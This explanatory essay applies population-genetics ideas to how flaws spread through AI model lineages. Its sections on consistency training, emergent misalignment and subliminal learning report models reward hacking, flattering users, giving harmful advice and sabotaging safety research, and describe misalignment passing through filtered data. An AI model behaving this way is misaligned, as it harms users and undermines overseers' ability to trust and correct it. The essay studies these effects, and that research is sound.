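| Rare content disappears | Loss of rare alleles |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Fixation |
| Whole categories disappear or blur together | Loss of common alleles, but nothing that matches blurring |
| The model produces content unlike any real data | New mutations |
| Average error rises at all, rises sharply or grows without limit | Falling fitness, from any cause |
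| More data bring less improvement than before | None |

A single experiment can show one kind of collapse without another. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each model fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve's width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders at random, not because variety is lost. If a model's average bluntness behaved like this, it could drift a long way in either direction, with no tendency to become more harmful.

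Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely in pretraining, because developers keep existing internet data when they train new models and their filters are improving. They do expect some rare content to disappear, but cannot predict how much or how quickly.

Research in 2026 has mostly supported the distinction between replacing data and accumulating them. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships, the error grows without limit with probability one if new data replace old, and that with probability one it does not if data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had shown only that the average error stays bounded, a weaker guarantee for any single chain of models. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, a type often used to generate images,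 that learn from a mixture of fresh real data and the latest model's output. In one example with 10% real data, errors accumulated and the output became more spread out, whereas drift causes narrowing.

Accumulation does not always prevent collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model, the amount of real data that remains and the growth of the training set. It cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) gives one such condition for models that estimate the centre and spread of a bell curve from accumulating data. The condition limits how the model-generated share of each new batch may vary from round to round. When it holds, the estimates converge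 on the true values even though real data become a vanishing fraction of the total.

A chain is healthy in these results if its error stays bounded or shrinks. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard: a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A chain can meet the first standard but not the second. It can also meet both and still lose a rare fact, because that fact hardly affects the average error.

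The case for accumulation is strongest for pretraining, the stage Schaeffer and colleagues discuss. Later training often uses much smaller datasets, and Gilestro cites documented cases in which models produced over 98% of the data. Full replacement is a more realistic assumption there, and the data may include few examples of a particular question. But even a high share of synthetic data produces drift over many generations only if each model learns from its predecessor's output. If developers return to the same original teacher every time, sampling errors do not build up from one model to the next.

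## Can repeated fine-tuning on one source fix an unwanted behaviour?

Repeated fine-tuning on one source can at least make an unwanted behaviour very common. In the best-documented cases, a reward, a set of bad examples or a widely shared preference pushed the models in one direction, so the cause was not drift. Chance may have influenced which odd habit was available to spread, and it affects how models behave in situations that the training data do not cover.

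### How to tell drift from selection

Either drift or selection could take a habit from 10% of answers to all of them, so a single chain of models cannot show which is at work. Repeated runs from the same starting point can, because selection pushes in a consistent direction and drift does not. If only drift acts, the habit will spread to every answer in about one chain in ten and disappear from the rest. Under strong selection, or any strong bias that the runs share, nearly all the chains will end in the same place.

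If a behaviour starts out rare, a few runs can be enough to show that something other than drift is probably spreading it. The chance that drift would take a behaviour from 1% of answers to all of them in three separate runs is one in a million. Three runs in which the behaviour disappears are much weaker evidence, because drift would produce that result 97% of the time.

The test has two weaknesses. First, most experiments repeat the training on the same examples and vary only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. If the dataset contains an odd mixture of examples by chance, every run trains on that mixture and the runs agree. To detect that kind of drift, researchers would have to collect new data for each run. Second, agreement between runs doesn't distinguish selection from other shared biases, such as a network's tendency to sharpen its data. To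 tell them apart, researchers need to remove the selection step and see whether the change persists.

Africa and Mani (2026) made this comparison at the UK AI Security Institute and reported it in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training trains a model to agree with itself. In one version, the model writes three answers to a question, and the developer fine-tunes it on the answer it is most confident in. The researchers gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven such methods in more than 600 runs.

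| Fault | Example | Share of runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Broad misconduct after training on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | Judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance" | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% |

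Under drift, each fault should have become more common about as often as it became less common. Only spurious correlations fit that pattern, and even they might be explained by biases that push different models in different directions. Many of the runs began from the same few models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

Africa and Mani then fine-tuned models on a single answer to each question, generated by taking the most likely next word at each step. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It rose by 4.2 points when they selected the most confident answer, and by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts. Selection and revision therefore seem to have caused the increases. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points without any selection, which suggests a bias in self-training itself.

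These experiments used one round of consistency training, so they show which way a fault changed but not whether more rounds would bring it to fixation. The change also depended on the model. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama 3.1 versions that had only been pretrained, but barely changed in versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best record of a behaviour spreading through successive commercial models is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had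 risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which came with instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

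The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used a reward during training to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff compared the reward's scores for answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and answers with those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. If the words had no effect on the reward, those answers would have scored higher in only about half the datasets.

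OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As training went on, however, creature words became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests that reusing the models' output reinforced the habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it produces during training.
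3. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified. The company does not estimate how much of the increase came from reusing answers and how much from the reward alone.

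In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

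Drift is a poor explanation for a habit that kept growing over several releases and that a reward favoured in most datasets. Hitchhiking fits better, because OpenAI wanted a playful style and mentions of goblins spread with it, although nobody wanted them. Chance may still have determined which habit spread with the style. In animals, the variants that hitchhike are those that happened to lie near the favoured mutation when it arose. If the early playful answers had featured wizards, ChatGPT might have acquired a wizard habit instead, but there is no way to rerun its history and check.

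Selection may also have favoured mentions of goblins. The reward may have responded to the words themselves, or to other playful features of the answers that contained them. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and scoring it again would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed a suspected cue on its own. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. One of its mathematics datasets contained many problems in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many solutions that used a Python tool. When the researchers added LaTeX commands to other problems without changing the mathematics, the model wrote code for the tool 50% more often. It had learned to link LaTeX with the tool, since the two occurred together in the data. Tülu 3 could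 not run the tool and sometimes invented the tool's output, so the model's accuracy fell.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to many other kinds of bad conduct, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on requests for code paired with replies that contained security flaws, which the users had not asked for and the replies did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

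The experiment had two controls. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither seemed to cause broad misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching dataset did affect GPT-4.1. When they worded ordinary questions like the requests in that dataset, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code.

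Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three random seeds. In every subject, training on wrong answers caused broad misconduct, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

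Drift would not take separate runs from almost no misconduct to a similar kind of misconduct each time. Other training methods have also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues produced it by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. The post *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* quotes Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage AI safety research.

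The rate of misconduct varies with the data and the test. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models, from zero to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in datasets of constant size. Misconduct appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had a mild effect only when it made up three quarters of the data.

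Two other studies count against drift. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary how strongly each example changes the model as training proceeds. No schedule meaningfully reduced general misconduct while teaching the model the advice equally well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted, before any fine-tuning, which questions would bring out the worst answers. They did this by measuring how closely the original model's internal activity on each question resembled its activity on the training data. The closer the match, the worse the answers tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance from the training data and misconduct averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Chance in training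 could not produce a pattern predictable from the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

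Chance matters in situations where the training data don't determine how a model should behave. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples. Every example came with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They repeated the training with ten random seeds, then asked the models their names under the new instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies.

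The training data did not show how to respond to the new instruction, so training did little to favour one response over another. The response therefore resembles a neutral trait, and here identical starting points did lead to different results. However, the experiment covered only one round of training.

### One change with many effects

In genetics, pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. In Mendel's peas, the allele for white flowers also removes the colour from the seed coat, so selecting for white flowers changes the seeds too. Emergent misalignment looks similar, because training a model to write insecure code also changes its answers about history or medicine.

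Wang and colleagues found a possible mechanism using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The researchers think models learn such characters in pretraining, and training on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely.

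No single feature accounts for all the unwanted behaviour, though. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model suggest breaking the law more often, but it didn't increase factual errors. Other features could cause those errors. Li and colleagues compared the internal changes that different datasets produced in the same model. The changes from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, averaging 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The figure for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code change from the model trained on bad medical advice made it behave worse.

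The form of the examples also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Misalignment therefore looks more like a trait influenced by several genes with overlapping effects than one controlled by a single gene.

Sexual reproduction can eventually separate a hitchhiking variant from the favoured one because each has its own locus. In pleiotropy, the unwanted and favoured traits are harder to separate because the same allele causes both. Emergent misalignment falls in between. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers like code, the figure rose to 25%. The ordinary conversations had prevented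 the misconduct in most situations, but not in those that resembled the bad examples.

### How easily does good training reverse it?

Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

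Such a fast recovery suggests that GPT-4o had never lost its good behaviour, so fixation is a poor description of what fine-tuning on insecure code did to it.

The speed of recovery may partly reflect how researchers build their datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They studied one small model with eight test questions, which isn't enough to prove that fast recovery is always an illusion, but their result is a reason to check other datasets for similar differences.

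A recovery can also be incomplete in ways that a standard test does not detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When instructed to format their answers like code, they gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. That rate is still low, so the good examples had removed most of the misconduct.

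### Does preference training make models alike?

Many developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first fit a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point, and a number called β sets the penalty for moving. In theory, the best compromise multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by

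e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. If 60% of people prefer A, the usual fitting method makes Δ equal to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a β of 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 58. An answer that the model originally gave 10% of the time would then appear 87% of the time, and one that started at 50% would reach 98%.

Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows how a modest majority preference among raters can become nearly universal in a model's answers. A preferred answer that started at 10% would become dominant in every chain, whereas under drift it would do so in one chain in ten. Developers whose raters had similar tastes would therefore end up with similar models.

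Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for such similarity in more than 70 language models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

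In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that 20–32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say whether the models are unusually alike.

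Despite this criticism, the river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the figure is not typical. Still, if the companies' models had drifted independently, they would have settled on different metaphors. The river had not reached fixation, because some answers used other images, and the researchers could make answers more varied by changing the prompt.

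Neither study shows that preference training caused the similarity, because neither compared the same models before and after that training. The models may have learned the river from human writing, where it is an old image, or from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues report that reward models predicted people's ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. Such a reward model could favour one taste over equally reasonable others, but the study did not measure how much this narrows a model's answers.

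Africa and Mani provide more direct evidence that a reward model can push behaviour in a consistent direction. When they used a reward model to choose which of a model's own answers to train it on, sycophancy rose while reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell, as had happened with their consistency methods.

### What a narrow source leaves out

A narrow source can cause an unwanted behaviour even if every example in it is correct. To create sycophantic models, Africa and Mani used conversations in which a user proposed the correct answer to a mathematics problem and the model confirmed it. Afterwards, the models also confirmed wrong answers. Nothing in the data distinguished agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with everyone.

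A large dataset can have the same weakness if it is narrow on one point. Tülu 3 learned from about 940,000 examples, of which roughly 250 rejected false claims about inventions. One asked when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply correctly said that he did not. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained it after either removing some of the rejections or adding questions about real inventions. Both changes made the mistake less common, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

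Counterexamples help only if they cover the situation in which the behaviour appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of recipes, of which 80% were safe recipes without fish and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model showed no misconduct on ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

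Drift could contribute to shared flaws by determining which counterexamples a dataset contains. Suppose one in a thousand examples from some source would correct a bad habit. A developer who takes 250 examples at random has a 78% chance of getting no corrections. If five developers each take their own 250, the chance that all five get none is 29%. If they all use the same 250, that chance is 78%, and their models may then learn the same habit without any further chance events.

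## How does reliance on one model lineage spread a flaw?

If every system in a fleet descends from one trained model, they all start with that model's flaws, so the flaws don't have to spread slowly through drift. Related models can also pass traits to one another through data that seem unrelated to those traits. But models from separate developers make many of the same mistakes, so a shared ancestor is only part of the explanation for shared flaws.

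### The founder effect

When a few individuals start a new population, they carry only a small sample of the old population's genes, so a variant that was rare may by chance be common among them. Biologists call this the founder effect. Around 1775, a typhoon struck the Pacific atoll of Pingelap and left about 20 survivors, one of whom seems to have carried a recessive allele that causes total colour blindness. Between 4% and 10% of the islanders now have the condition, compared with about one person in 30,000 elsewhere.

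Most of that rise came after the typhoon. One copy of the allele among 20 people is a frequency of 2.5%. If people pair at random, a rate of 4–10% implies an allele frequency of 20–32%, so drift in the small population that followed probably caused most of the increase.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases one. If one version has a flaw that the tests do not detect, and the versions are otherwise equally good, the developer has a 5% chance of releasing that version. A neutral variant at a frequency of 5% has the same chance of fixation, but drift takes generations to fix a variant, whereas releasing the flawed version gives the whole fleet the flaw at once.

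### Models that pass the same test

That example assumes that equally good candidates can differ in hidden ways. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's test but behave differently in other conditions, a problem that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification in 2020.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured the effect in an IBM speech-recognition model. They fine-tuned it six times from identical weights on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed, which mainly affected the order of the examples. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

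Of the six models, the one with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who relied on the audiobook test would have released the worst model for the Common Voice volunteers. In another set of recordings, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and their rate varied by 4.68 points between runs.

The differences between groups depended less on the seed when the researchers trained on 960 hours of more varied speech, but the seed still mattered somewhat. They also trained a larger version of the model three times, and the three runs varied by 2.66 points on Common Voice.

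Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models in a similar way in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models' predictions became more alike for common words than for rare ones. Larger models grew more similar again late in training, but small ones did not. The founder effect may therefore be weaker in large models and strongest for rare subjects, which tests are least likely to cover.

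### How concentrated are model lineages?

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* mapped the recorded ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The families varied greatly in shape. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Some other families had chains almost 40 generations long.

The study reports 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and about 120 million pairs of models fine-tuned from the same parent. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have about a 1 in 150 chance of sharing a parent. By this rough estimate of concentration, the effective number of parents is about 150.

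There must be fewer separate lineages than parents, because many of those parents share ancestors. The study also treats different sizes of one developer's model as unrelated, although the developer may have trained them on much the same data. It counts uploads, many of which hardly anyone uses, so deployed systems could be much more concentrated.

The researchers compared the models' labels, such as licence and language, not their behaviour. Two models fine-tuned from one parent were more alike than either was to the parent, because siblings tended to change in the same directions, towards permissive licences and English-only support. Their documentation was also about half as long as the parent's. Random copying errors would change each sibling in its own way, leaving siblings less alike than parent and child. The researchers call these one-way changes "drifts", which is nearly the opposite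 of what geneticists mean by the word.

Ancestry is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, as the blogger manlius points out about the Model Atlas, a similar map by Horwitz and colleagues. Descendants of one model can come to behave differently, and unrelated models can acquire similar abilities.

### Distillation between companies

Some developers do not disclose which models theirs descend from. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies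 described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

Some details of the advisory look unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (Associated Press, *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, 2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a Reuters investigation (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for the companies' progress,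 alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe widespread industrial use of distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

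OpenAI's and Alibaba's models look like separate lineages, but after such a distillation project, both could share a habit found in o1's answers. Distillation from several teachers may weaken this effect. If a company takes a quarter of its examples from each of four American models, a habit unique to one of them will appear in at most a quarter of the data. The advisory is about copying abilities and gives no evidence that flaws have spread the same way.

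### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might hope to keep a teacher's bad habits out of a student by filtering the teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can fail, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats.
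2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". The resulting data never mention cats.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes shows the teacher's obsession with cats.

Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code and passed on its broad misalignment through number sequences. Abilities can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered a set of general instructions. Training on those answers made a student built on the same model 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, and the gain was 32.5 points in another version of the experiment. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

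Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. If they do, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on one task also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student can pick up the teacher's other traits. If they start with different weights, the same step need not make the student more like the teacher in other respects.

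Tests on larger models support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured tigers, the OLMo student chose tigers 6.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% before.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between unrelated models. They worked mostly with Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and trained many students with different settings. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. By chance, this figure would rarely exceed about 4%.

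| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

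Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. A filter that looks for mentions of the animal would find nothing in such data. In other models, the signal seems to depend more on context. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking those positions mostly prevents transfer.

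A shared ancestor mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In those experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Companies that distil a rival's chatbot usually see only its text, so the weaker transfer in the table is more relevant to them. A developer distilling its own models can use the full probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability suffered.

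Hidden traits should therefore spread most easily within a lineage, while habits that are visible in the text can also pass between lineages.

### Do separate developers' models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

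Most of this overlap also appeared between models from different companies. In the first collection, two such models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed, and coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points. In the second, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these connections.

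A Google model and one from the company Writer appeared closely related: when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Undeclared links might also explain some of the overlap between other companies' models.

Similar training data or the questions could also produce similar errors. If one wrong option is more plausible than the others, even independent models will often choose it. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline, and the study cannot show how much of the overlap comes from a common lineage.

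### What changes when systems fail together?

Suppose ten systems each fail on 1% of inputs. If they are identical, they all fail on the same 1%. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given input is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. The middle column of the table assumes that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all ten and the rest are independent.

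| | Identical systems | A tenth of failures shared | Independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10^20 |

Even a small shared cause of failure removes most of the protection that independent models would give. Models from ten companies could differ in most respects and still fail together far more often than if their failures were independent.

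The three arrangements have the same average number of failures, so they are equally bad if each failure adds the same harm. In catastrophes, though, harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If one hospital's diagnostic system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but if every hospital's system fails on the same new disease, there may be nowhere to send them. Variety makes total failure much rarer, though it makes small failures more frequent.

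Variety is a disadvantage when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Someone who wants help making a weapon can ask ten chatbots and needs only one to comply. The chance of success, using the figures in the table, is 9.6% if the ten chatbots are independent and 1% if they are identical.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%. However, some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, and separate human recruiters might have rejected them too.

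Shared errors also weaken checks by other AI systems. If a model and its checker each fail on 1% of cases independently, both fail on only one case in 10,000, but if they fail on the same cases, the checker catches none of the model's errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched mistakes in the key.

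### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop. Most of the plants were vulnerable because they had Texas cytoplasm, which breeders had adopted to save labour in producing hybrid seed. To produce this seed, a company has to stop the plants that bear it from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by removing the tassels, which release the pollen. Plants with Texas cytoplasm made no fertile pollen, so this work was unnecessary.

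By 1970, roughly 85% of US corn had Texas cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it contains mitochondria, which have a little DNA of their own. A corn plant inherits its mitochondria from the parent that bears the seed. A new strain of the southern corn leaf blight fungus produced a toxin that attacked the mitochondria in Texas cytoplasm. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that plants with this cytoplasm were unusually vulnerable to the disease.

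Farmers were growing many hybrids with varied nuclear genes, but counting the varieties would not have revealed the component that most of them shared. Counting AI companies could mislead in the same way if their models have a common teacher or dataset.

The corn became uniform because breeders chose Texas cytoplasm to save money, not because of drift. The mitochondrial gene that prevented fertile pollen also made the plants sensitive to the toxin. The vulnerability therefore spread by pleiotropy and did farmers little harm until the new strain of fungus arrived.

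### Waymo's freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on one highway, and that a separate incident on another highway involved Highway Patrol vehicles.

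Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued.

Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, but we can learn little from one driver's mistake about how the next will drive. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, which may be why Waymo stopped freeway rides in states whose regulators had not ordered it to. These reports contain no evidence that drift caused the problem.

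Robotaxis that share a flaw can fail together and still be safer on average than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

### The case for one shared system

A shared system also gives its developer more experience in which to find flaws. Suppose a flaw causes one incident per million rides. A fleet providing 500,000 rides a week would have its first incident after about two weeks on average. If ten companies with separate software split those rides equally, and each had a different but equally frequent flaw, each company would wait about 20 weeks on average. If every flaw took one incident to discover and repair, the ten companies would have ten incidents in total, compared with one for the single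 fleet. A single developer can also afford more testing than any of ten smaller ones.

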